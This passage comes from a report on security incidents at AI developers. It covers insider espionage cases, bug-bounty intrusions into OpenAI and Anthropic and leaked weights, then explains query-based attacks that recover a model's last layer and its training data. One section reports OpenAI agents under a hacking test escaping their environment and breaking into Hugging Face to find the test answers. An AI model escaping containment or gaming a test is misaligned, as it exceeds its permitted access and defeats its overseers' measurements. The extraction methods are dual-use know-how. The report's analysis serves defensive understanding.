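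Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers deny that he has covert ties to the Saudi government and describe him as an overcurious tinkerer. Prosecutors wrote in October that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

Prosecutors have also changed their account of the evidence. In mid-November they told the court that they knew of no evidence that the defendant had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November a prosecutor said that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that Magistrate Judge Alex Tse nevertheless released him that day on a $1 million bond, remarking that there was "no spy story" at that point. The next day prosecutors asked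 the court to revoke his release, and it scheduled a hearing for 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). The trial is set for 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to seek a delay.

### Why the charge is interception

The indictment of 27 October contains one count, the unlawful interception of oral communications between about 28 September and 5 October. The maximum sentence is five years. Federal wiretap law makes it a crime to intentionally use a device to capture a conversation that the speakers reasonably expect to be private.

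This is much easier to prove than theft of a trade secret. Prosecutors don't have to identify a secret, show that OpenAI took reasonable measures to protect it, or say who would have benefited. Even a recording of executives discussing something trivial could be enough. However, federal law generally lets people record conversations they are part of, so it matters that prosecutors say Alfozan did not attend the meetings.

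The charge also let the FBI act before it knew what was on the devices. More charges could follow, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). So far, the prosecution has not tried to prove that the defendant was a spy.

### Suing a departing employee

A company can also go to court without waiting for a prosecutor. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI. According to xAI, he admitted taking files when the company confronted him. In early September a federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI as a precaution, without deciding whether he had stolen anything.

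The main advantage of a civil suit is speed. Within days, a judge can order someone to return files or stay away from certain work, whereas Ding's prosecution took nearly two years to reach a verdict. The company also only has to prove that its account is more likely true than not.

xAI then sued OpenAI itself, accusing it of recruiting xAI staff to obtain trade secrets. In February 2026 a judge dismissed that complaint but allowed xAI to file a revised one. Hiring someone who has taken secrets doesn't by itself make the new employer liable. The former employer must connect the new one to the theft, for example by showing that it knowingly acquired or used the material.

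### What each side contributed

In both criminal cases the company noticed first, and its own records pointed to a suspect. Google had network logs and camera footage of the badge scans. OpenAI had cameras, records of queries to its AI tool and security staff who could search the building. It also said it used its own models to work out what the recorder was and where it came from.

The FBI searched private accounts and devices, including Alfozan's personal computer, where agents found the alleged recordings. Without those searches, OpenAI might have known about two recorders but not about the hundreds of audio files.

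The cases also suggest that a company should be careful about confronting a suspect. Google interviewed Ding and accepted his written assurance, and he then downloaded the files. OpenAI watched the room, and the suspect was arrested only nine days after the hidden recorder was found. The comparison is a little unfair to Google, because a hidden recorder is obviously suspicious, while an engineer's upload may have an innocent explanation.

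### Who appears in court, and who doesn't

Court records can't show how common insider theft is because they leave out employees who were never caught and those whom companies dismissed quietly to avoid publicity. Google found Ding's main theft after learning about his pitch to investors, so a more discreet engineer might have escaped detection.

Both men are foreign nationals, but that is weak evidence about other employees. AI developers employ many engineers from abroad, and investigators who concentrate on one nationality will find more suspects of that nationality. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that in April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if the case had involved a different country. He still upheld the theft convictions and rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

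Suspicion can also lead to charges when no crime has occurred. US prosecutors accused the scientist Anming Hu of defrauding NASA by concealing links to China, but a judge acquitted him after finding no evidence that he had intended to deceive the agency. Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* reports that Hu's lawyer attributed the case to pressure on the FBI to find Chinese economic espionage.

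Alfozan's citizenship is relevant to bail but not to whether he planted the recorder. The United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia, and he had booked a one-way flight there. Prosecutors reminded the court that Ali Alzabarah, a former Twitter employee accused of helping Saudi officials, had left the country before he could be charged. Alzabarah's colleague Ahmad Abouammo, whom a jury convicted in 2022 of spying for Saudi officials, was a citizen of the United States and Lebanon, so a company that watched only its Saudi employees would have missed him.

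## Break-ins and accidental exposures in incident reports

Linwei Ding and Abdulrahman Alfozan both had access as staff, while an outsider has to gain it first. Few cases involving outsiders reach court, so the public usually learns about them from the company, the intruder or a journalist. Each of these sources has an interest in how serious the incident looks, and their accounts aren't tested by cross-examination.

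### An intruder in OpenAI's staff discussions

In early 2023, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times revealed this in July 2024, citing two people familiar with the incident. According to the newspaper, the hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models.

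OpenAI's executives told employees and the board about the hack in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. No information about customers or partners had been stolen, and the executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but the FBI is better equipped than a company to identify an intruder, and a skilled spy would try to look like a lone hacker.

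The harm is also hard to judge. A forum where researchers discuss unpublished work is a likely place to find algorithmic insights, but the hacker might equally have obtained only gossip and half-finished ideas.

### From a public forum to OpenAI's main code repository

Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which invite outside researchers to look for security flaws under published rules and pay them for what they report. In July 2026, three researchers at Hacktron AI, a security start-up, tested OpenAI's security through such a programme and reached its private code.

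The researchers began at OpenAI's public discussion forum, which runs on another company's software, Discourse. Discourse processed images with an outdated component that contained a flaw. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, reports that the component's developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, but that Discourse had not adopted the fix.

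The flaw let the researchers take control of the forum's server, where they found authentication tokens, which keep users logged in. Users could sign in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts, and the same tokens worked on ChatGPT. Some belonged to OpenAI employees. One employee had connected Codex, the company's coding assistant, to its private code on GitHub, so the researchers could enter the main repository in that employee's name. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, reports that they went from the first bug to repository access in less than 72 hours.

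Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, says the attempt began on 23 July. Deutscher gives dates in June, but the researchers relied on a Claude model that Anthropic released only in late July. The researchers had access to a special version of Claude Opus 4.8 for qualified security practitioners, but it couldn't produce a reliable attack on the forum. Its successor, Opus 5, succeeded after working alone for about four hours on the researchers' own copy of the forum software.

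Some news reports said the break-in cost under $3,000. NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI* attributes that sum to a wider two-month project, which also found flaws in systems at Slack, Zoom and Meta. The sum covers the use of AI but not the researchers' wages. RAND would associate a budget of that size with an individual professional hacker (OC2), though this project took three specialists two months. Criminals may already have similar help. ThreatDown, a security firm, told the Journal that people can buy illicit access to specially enabled accounts like Hacktron's for as little as $800.

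The repository is called Monorepo. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Journal that it holds the company's algorithmic secrets, but they did not think it contained model weights. To prove they had got in, the researchers proposed adding their team's name to a documentation file. They then stopped, and nobody accepted the change.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*, Hacktron's researchers say they neither studied nor downloaded the source code. OpenAI said its review had found "limited reads" of code changes and of descriptive information about private repositories. A record of a code change normally contains some code, so the two statements don't quite match, but neither suggests that anyone copied the repository. The researchers also wrote that they could in theory have reached other services connected to employees' accounts, such as Slack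 and email.

OpenAI learned about the intrusion from the people who had carried it out. According to Deutscher, they reported the problem about three hours after entering the forum, then took over the employee's account to see how far the problem went. OpenAI confirmed the fix about 14 hours after the first report. It also narrowed the permissions attached to forum logins and cancelled the affected logins.

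OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. According to InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026), the payment covered only the fault in OpenAI's sign-in system, because the forum was formally outside the bounty programme. Part of the test may therefore have been unauthorised, although OpenAI publicly thanked the researchers for it.

Keeping so much code in one repository makes it easier for engineers and their AI assistants to work across projects, but it also makes access harder to restrict. GitHub's read permissions apply to a whole repository, so an account that can open one folder can open all of them. Reviewers can block a harmful change before it takes effect, but code review doesn't stop a thief from reading the code. Erik Avakian, a former security chief for the state of Pennsylvania, told Plumb that companies should list every credential their coding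 assistants use and check what each one gives access to. He also thinks that code needing different levels of protection may belong in separate repositories.

In July 2026, Hacktron proved that a small, skilled team could reach OpenAI's code. The fix for the image component had been public for about a year, which gave others time to notice the same opening, but there is no public evidence that a foreign state or anyone else used it.

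The delay in adopting that fix is a common problem. Fortune (2026) covered a briefing, with contributions from more than 250 security leaders, that treats finding flaws as the easier part. Companies also have to decide which flaws pose a real risk and repair those before someone turns them into working attacks. An image component on a discussion forum would probably not have been a high priority.

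Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in September that the company had since put a quarter of its production engineers on defensive work. Those engineers found and fixed what he called "a number of serious issues". He was also responding to the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened two weeks before Hacktron's test.

### Anthropic's office software

In October 2026, the cybersecurity start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that Cathedral's researchers had entered Anthropic's internal systems while taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme. Cathedral sells AI-based cybersecurity to companies and the US government. Its founders previously worked for DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office.

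Cathedral's AI agents got into Anthropic's systems in less than 12 hours, through commercial software that Anthropic uses for sales and administration. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) points out that thousands of companies with no connection to AI use the same products. The 12 hours cover only the successful attempt, which Anthropic says followed several days of failed attempts to break into its own software, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

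The researchers reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offer details, and Slack messages in which employees discussed advanced models. Anthropic confirmed the researchers had entered a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which also held business contacts and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said they had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, the code of its AI systems or the model weights.

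Neither that list nor OpenAI's statement about the hidden recorder mentions algorithmic insights. Without knowing which Slack messages Cathedral saw, an outsider can't tell whether they contained any.

Anthropic says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It told federal officials and switched off the affected products until their makers confirmed the repairs. It has found no sign that anyone else used the flaws. Infobae objects that noticing the intrusion didn't stop it, since the researchers still had time to reach salaries and transcripts. The criticism is fair, though early detection limited how long they had access.

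Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about whether the test followed the rules. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking the bounty programme's requirement to disclose everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with normal research practice. Only a full record of the activity would settle this, and neither company has published one.

They also disagree about what the findings mean. In a draft report reviewed by The Washington Post, Cathedral described a serious gap between new attack methods and the defences around America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic says this exaggerates the national security implications. Anthropic has a reputation to protect, and Cathedral sells a remedy for the danger it describes. Investors value the young company at $1.4 billion, and three federal agencies recently signed contracts with it, according to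 the Russian business site Inc. Russia. OpenAI later hired it too.

The Post asked Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI start-up Cognition, to review the findings. He said the researchers had found something big and Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers much better. He also called third-party connections a huge problem for every company, so the incident reflects less on Anthropic in particular.

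TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* quotes an unnamed senior official in the Trump administration, who said that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind. The group includes a former chief data officer of the Pentagon. The official's inference about China's ability is still reasonable, because leading intelligence services have more money and experience than a start-up, but it is not evidence that China, or anyone else, has tried.

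Infobae describes each AI laboratory as two companies. One builds the model under heavy protection, and the other pays salaries and books meetings with the same software that ordinary businesses use. Infobae counts Hacktron's test, the recorder at OpenAI and Cathedral's test as three intrusions through the second company, none of which came close to reaching a model.

This is a useful way to think about where attackers enter, but it overstates how well the first company was protected. Hacktron reached the repository that reportedly holds OpenAI's algorithmic secrets. As far as anyone has said, two of the three intruders never tried to reach the weights, so that they didn't reach them is poor evidence that the protection works. Anthropic's statement that Cathedral spent days on its own software without success is better evidence, though it comes from the company itself.

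### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

AI agents, rather than a human, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on OpenAI models, and OpenAI was measuring how well those models could hack in a test environment with no direct internet access. The agents got out of that environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

- On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by the agents. On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
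- On 4 July, heavy use by the agents put an internal software server out of action. In its timeline, OpenAI dates the rebuilding of that server to 8 July, when it also revoked the agents' credentials and tightened access.
- On 11 July, the models broke into Hugging Face, whose own monitoring caught them, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.
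- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI established on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.
- On 21 July, OpenAI told the public, as Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*, reported that day.
- On 28 July, Hugging Face published a detailed technical timeline. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that readers were still waiting for OpenAI to explain fully how the agents had escaped.
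- On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report. OpenAI had asked the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour independently.

The agents gained access to internal datasets and credentials, according to Fortune (2026), and to a production database that held the answers to the test. Test answers contain no information about how to build a model, but a developer has reason to guard them because once a model has seen them, its score no longer measures what it can do.

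OpenAI disclosed that its models had used four accounts on four outside services during the incident. They relayed traffic through one, stored data in another, and only read the contents of the other two. The company said it was notifying the services' owners directly.

According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face also had to correct its blog post on 29 July to make clear that nobody had compromised Modal, a cloud computing company. One of Modal's customers had left a service open to the internet, and the agents used it as a base. Readers of the first version could have wrongly blamed Modal, even though Hugging Face, the victim, had published unusually thorough information about the incident.

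OpenAI's staff had a warning two weeks before the break-in and misjudged it. Their decision looks bad in hindsight, but an alert during a hacking test is hard to interpret because the test is supposed to produce suspicious activity.

### Files left in the open

Some material leaks without a break-in. In February 2023, Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

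The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 130 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Limits on outgoing data would not have prevented the leak, because Meta was sending the files to people it had approved. Once the link was public, the company could ask websites to take copies down but could not recall what people had downloaded. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops.

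It is hard to say how much harm the leak did. Meta let almost anyone download the next version that July, which suggests it no longer thought it had much to lose. A similar leak today would be more serious if it came from a developer that keeps its weights closed because of what the model can do.

In January 2025, the cloud security firm Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chat histories and secret access keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz contacted the company, and Wiz published its findings on 29 January.

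Wiz found the database within minutes. Criminals constantly scan the internet for such openings, so someone else may well have seen it first. The keys were potentially more serious than the logs, because a key can give access to other systems, and a company that finds one exposed has to replace it even if there is no sign of misuse.

Anthropic accidentally exposed files twice within a week. In late March 2026, outside researchers found that a wrong setting in the system behind its website had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files open to the public. They included a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, a model the company had not yet revealed. Anthropic blamed human error and closed access after a journalist asked about the files.

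A few days later, on 31 March, the company published an update to Claude Code, its programming tool, with a file that let anyone reconstruct the tool's roughly half a million lines of source code. A researcher noticed within hours and announced it online, and copies spread faster than Anthropic could have them removed. The company called the release a packaging mistake and said it had exposed no customer data or credentials.

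Neither mistake exposed model weights, but the code let competitors see how Anthropic instructs and controls its model inside a successful product. It also contained references to unannounced features. This development work is valuable, even if it can't help anyone train a rival to Claude.

Both cases also weaken any later claim to secrecy. A company can still argue that it took reasonable measures and made an honest mistake, but once thousands of people have read the code, it is hard to tell whether a competitor learned something from it or worked it out independently.

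### Suppliers and shared logins

The incidents from 2026 fit the high rating that RAND's experts gave to attacks through software suppliers. Hacktron gained access through forum software and Cathedral through office software. A breach at Mercor, a supplier of training data, shows how one weak product can affect several AI developers at once.

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write and grade training examples for AI models. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. On 24 March 2026, attackers published tampered versions of LiteLLM, a free software package that programmers use to connect their products to AI models. A week later, Mercor confirmed that it was among the thousands of companies affected.

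An extortion group claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data. Mercor did not confirm that figure, which the group had reason to exaggerate. Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated, and OpenAI looked into whether the breach had exposed its training data. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its users' data.

The instructions that came with the examples caused more concern than the individual examples. A developer that commissions training data has to explain which tasks it wants specialists to write and how they should grade the answers. Those explanations can reveal what the developer thinks its next model needs, and a rival can't buy that sort of algorithmic insight from a public data broker. Mercor's files could also expose the specialists, who had given the company personal details to get work.

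A developer can do little once a supplier has exposed its material. It can secure its own buildings and networks well, but a supplier that serves three competitors holds material from all three and may protect it no better than an ordinary startup would.

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online chat had been using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without authorisation for about two weeks. Anthropic had decided not to offer the model to the general public because of its hacking abilities, and had given access only to selected organisations. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof.

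The group reportedly used access that one member had through work for an Anthropic contractor, and guessed where the model was located online. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, and said it had no evidence that its own systems were affected. Members of the group told Bloomberg that they only wanted to try new models and had not used this one for hacking, which nobody outside Anthropic can easily check.

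They never had the weights, so Anthropic could end their access, which Meta could not do with LLaMA. But while the access lasted, they could use abilities that the company considered too dangerous to sell openly.

Some press reports say the access came through accounts and keys shared by several people at contractors. When people share a login, the company can tell from its records which account did something, but not who was using it. It also can't lock out one person without locking out the rest, and colleagues may keep using the login after someone has left.

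Hacktron exploited another kind of sharing, in which one person's login opens many services. This is convenient for employees and can be safer than making them remember ten passwords. But the login is only as safe as the least protected service that accepts it, and at OpenAI those services included a discussion forum. A company can reduce the risk by making each service's tokens work only for that service. OpenAI did roughly this when it narrowed the permissions.

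The damage from a breach at a supplier depends on what its customers have let it access. Anthropic's contractor could let outsiders use a model but not obtain its weights, because the weights were stored elsewhere. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, was therefore a little too fatalistic when he told TechRadar that a company's security is "capped by the weakest vendor you integrate with".

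### How long the public waited

The table counts time from the first known access or, if the start of an exposure is unknown, from when someone found or reported it.

| Incident | Asset | Entry point | Discoverer | Time to public disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Staff discussions of model design | Internal messaging system | Not publicly known | More than a year |
| Meta, 2023 | LLaMA weights | Copies given to approved researchers | Users of a public message board | None: the leak was public |
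| DeepSeek, 2025 | Chat histories, access keys, logs | Database without a password | Wiz | Published soon after DeepSeek closed it |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Draft documents | Wrong setting in website system | Outside researchers | Published soon after Anthropic learned of it |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Source code of Claude Code | Packaging mistake | Outside researcher | Hours |
| Mercor, March 2026 | Training data and personal records (extent unconfirmed) | Tampered free software | Outside researchers found the tampering | About a week |
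| Anthropic, April 2026 | Use of Claude Mythos Preview | Contractor's access | Bloomberg, through the group itself | About two weeks |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Internal datasets, credentials, test answers | OpenAI agents under test | Hugging Face | Five days |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Main code repository | Forum software and shared sign-in | Hacktron | About eight weeks |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Staff records, business contacts, some Slack messages | Third-party office software | Cathedral; Anthropic noticed part of it | About three weeks |

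How quickly a company discloses an incident doesn't reliably show how honest it is. Anthropic could hardly have kept quiet about code that strangers were already copying, whereas OpenAI could keep its 2023 intrusion private until someone talked to a newspaper. A long delay can also be justified. Hacktron's flaw affected other companies that used the same component, and publishing early would have told attackers where to look. The law requires companies to disclose some incidents, but it may not cover the many thefts of technical know-how that involve no personal data.

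Outsiders found most of these problems. This makes the companies look inattentive, partly because researchers and journalists publish what they find, while a security team that stops an intruder at the first attempt usually has no reason to announce it. The table can't show how often security teams do this.

The list is even less informative about states. No government has been shown to be behind any of the ten incidents, but an intelligence service doesn't reveal a break-in by applying for a bounty or posting what it took on a message board. The LLaMA leak is the only one of the ten incidents in which a full set of weights got out. A state that had stolen a closed model's weights would lose much of the benefit if the developer found out.

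## Experiments that recover model details and training data from outputs

Outsiders can recover a little of a closed model's weights and training data without breaking into any system, by asking the model enough well-chosen questions. This works because the answers depend on the weights, and the weights depend on the training data. Researchers have attacked commercial models to measure how much can be recovered, and have published what they obtained and what they paid. Their results are easier to check than an incident report because others can repeat the method, at least until the provider changes its service.

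### Recovering a model's last layer

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered all the weights in one layer of each of two OpenAI models using only paid queries. A layer is one of the stages of calculation in a neural network.

They attacked the last layer because its arithmetic is simple. A language model writes one token at a time. It condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector, and the last layer turns that list into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. If p is the text so far and g(p) is the hidden vector, then

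scores = W × g(p)

where W is a fixed matrix, a table of weights with one row for each token and one column for each hidden number. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total.

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden vector. LLaMA 65B, the largest of the models that leaked from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden vector of 8,192 numbers. Its 32,000 token scores therefore can't vary independently, and the pattern in them reveals the size of the hidden vector.

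Suppose a model knows five words and computes two hidden numbers for each prompt. For prompts A, B and C, these are (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, −1). To score a word, the model multiplies each hidden number by the matching weight in that word's row and adds the results. The row for "bird" is (3, 1), so its score for prompt A is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7.

| Word | Row of W (secret) | Score, prompt A | Score, prompt B | Score, prompt C |
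| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat | 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| dog | 0, 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| fish | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| bird | 3, 1 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| ant | 1, −1 | 1 | −2 | 4 |

The attacker sees only the scores. For every word, the score for prompt C is twice the score for prompt A minus the score for prompt B. The scores for any further prompt would also be some mixture of those for A and B, because the model has only two hidden numbers to vary. The attacker can conclude that the hidden size is two.

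With a real model, the attacker sends random prompts until further answers add no new information. Rounding errors blur the result, so the researchers looked for the point at which the new information drops sharply. They first tried this on six open models whose true number of dimensions they could look up, and came within one of it for five. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, because, they found, the model in effect uses only 757 of its dimensions.

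The same scores also reveal the matrix, with one ambiguity. In the example, the columns for prompts A and B form a new table with the rows (2, 1), (1, 3), (3, 4), (7, 6) and (1, −2). This is W multiplied by an unknown two-by-two matrix, G. A model with the matrix W × G, and with hidden vectors adjusted by the inverse of G, would give exactly the same scores as the original:

(W × G) × (G⁻¹ × g(p)) = W × g(p)

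The attacker can't tell from the scores which version is real, so they recover W only "up to a linear change". The attacker's table still has much of the secret table's structure. For example, in both tables, the row for "fish" is the sum of the rows for "cat" and "dog".

The researchers knew of no commercial service that showed customers all the scores. However, OpenAI's API reported the logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers steer a model's wording by adding a bias, a number that raises or lowers the score of chosen tokens. Together these features made the attack practical.

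Suppose the API in the example reports only the two most likely words for prompt A. The attacker adds 100 to the score of "cat", so that the API reports it alongside "bird". Softmax computes both probabilities by dividing by the same total, which cancels when the attacker subtracts the log probability of "bird" from that of "cat", leaving 102 − 7 = 95. Subtracting the added 100 gives −5, so "cat" originally scored 5 less than "bird". The attacker repeats this for the other words and needs only these gaps, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

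With five tokens in each report, one question reveals four new scores, so a full list for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 questions. The attacker needs thousands of these lists, but each question can be just a few tokens long, which keeps the price down. The table gives the prices for five OpenAI models that were available on 1 January 2024.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the matrix |
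| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two GPT-3.5 sizes. The researchers had obtained the company's approval before extracting any weights, and they deleted the data afterwards. For ada and babbage, the average error in the recovered matrix was below 0.0007 after allowing for the linear change. Random weights would be off by about 0.02.

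OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested several defences, such as refusing requests that both use a bias and ask for probabilities. Each defence makes the API less useful to honest customers. Hiding the probabilities alone would not have been enough, because an attacker can raise a token's bias little by little until the model outputs it, then work out the score from that bias. The best version of this method needed about 15 times as many queries for each score. Another group of researchers discovered the same weakness independently, so a malicious attacker might have found it too.

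A model's hidden size is a fairly minor secret, though it tends to rise with the total number of weights, which developers often keep confidential. It is also the kind of architectural detail that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought outsiders could infer. The matrix holds only a small share of a model's weights. In LLaMA 65B, it measures 32,000 by 8,192 and holds about 262 million weights, or 0.4 per cent of the total. In the 7-billion-weight version, it holds just under 2 per cent.

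Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the next layer, because the calculations below the last one are not linear and the algebra no longer works. Other attacks have recovered a model's decoding algorithm (the rule for choosing a token from the probabilities) and certain prompts, according to *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024). The last-layer attack cost a few dollars and copied that layer exactly, up to the linear change, but none of these experiments produced a working copy of a leading model.

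### Recovering training data

Models also memorise some, but not all, of their training data. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines a passage as memorised when training has encoded it in the weights, so that the model gives it a very high probability. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce that passage.

*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes the standard test for whether a model has memorised training text. The tester takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50, and counts a success only if the model continues with exactly the other 50. On this test, many models have memorised roughly 1 per cent of their training data. However, the tester must already have the text, which someone trying to steal it usually lacks.

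Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, studied what training data someone could extract from a model without access to the training set. They began with nine open models whose training data anyone can inspect. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, had it write a billion tokens, and searched the output for passages of at least 50 tokens that matched the training data word for word. They chose 50 because unrelated news articles never shared a passage longer than 25 tokens, apart from quotations, and they doubled that to be safe.

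Between 0.2 and 1.4 per cent of each model's output was memorised text. Each model produced between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different memorised passages, and larger models generally produced more. An earlier attack on GPT-2 had confirmed only about 600, mainly because the team checked its results by hand and so missed most of the memorised text the model had produced.

The same method recovered almost nothing from gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. The researchers suspected that post-training had taught the model to behave like an assistant without removing what it had memorised. They found that asking it to repeat a single word forever could make it stop writing like an assistant and produce text like that of an ordinary web page, some of which was training data. The attack made the model output training data 150 times as often as in normal use.

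The researchers recovered more than ten thousand passages for $200, and estimated that spending more would yield over ten times as many. They reported the flaw to OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. The attack didn't work on any other commercial model they tried.

OpenAI's training set is secret, so the researchers compared the output with nine terabytes of public web text instead. This method makes the result reliable but limits it to passages that were already public. If the model also produced private or licensed material, the researchers could not have recognised it.

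The 10,000 recovered passages, at 50 tokens each, total 500,000 tokens, or one two-millionth of a trillion-token training set. A rival could not rebuild the data this way, though it might learn which sources the developer had used. The danger is greater for a person whose address or medical details appear in one of the passages.

Researchers have since reconstructed some copyrighted books almost in full from open-weight models, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Extraction has also become a recurring issue in copyright lawsuits.

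The newer methods account for chance. A model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities, so an attacker who fails once may succeed on a later attempt. If a model gives each of the 50 correct tokens in a passage a probability of 99 per cent, the chance of getting the whole passage right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent, and an attacker would need fewer than two attempts on average. At 90 per cent per token, the chance falls to about half a per cent and the average rises to 194 attempts. The standard test often makes only one attempt, so it would probably miss the passage in the second case, even though an attacker could extract it by trying repeatedly. The test also rejects a passage with one changed comma, a difference that would hardly matter to the owner of the text.

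These books may be unusually easy to extract, because models memorise more of what appears repeatedly in the training data, and fans and reviewers quote famous books widely online. A confidential document that appeared only once in the data would be less likely to be extractable. Someone who holds the weights can also calculate the probability of a passage directly, whereas a customer of a closed service has to pay for each attempt and get past its filters.

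### What hidden reasoning adds to a copy

Adversarial distillation can use a model's reasoning as well as its answers. Recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers usually show customers only a summary of these steps. The full record, called a reasoning trace, includes abandoned approaches and corrections, so it can be more useful for training another model than the answer alone.

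OpenAI measured how much more in an internal study, which it described on 20 November 2026 in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. In this kind of experiment, a "student" model learns from examples supplied by a "teacher" model. Every training run began from the same pretrained student, so any difference between the results could not come from one student starting out better.

The teacher model worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. One version of the student model learned from the teacher's final answers, summaries of its reasoning and its use of software tools, all of which a customer would normally see. The other version had the exact reasoning traces. OpenAI then tested both versions on cybersecurity.

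After the first round of training, in which the students imitated the teacher's examples, the student with the exact traces usually did better. OpenAI then trained both further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the student with the exact traces was then ahead only when both could use the largest amount of computing that OpenAI tested. With less computing, the student that had seen only the visible outputs did better.

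OpenAI takes this as a sign that hiding the reasoning can limit the transfer of hacking ability, but the results only partly support that view. Someone copying the model who can afford further training may lose little by not having the reasoning traces, except when running the finished model with a lot of computing power. That exception could still be important, because attackers would probably use the most computing power on the hardest attacks.

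The study also measured only the extra benefit of the traces. The comparison student had already learned from the teacher's answers and summaries, so the gap between the two students doesn't measure how much hacking ability a copyist could gain from the visible outputs alone. Other researchers have reconstructed plausible reasoning from a commercial model's answers and summaries, and students that learned from these reconstructions consistently beat students that learned only from the answers. A copyist can therefore still get useful training material when the exact traces are hidden.

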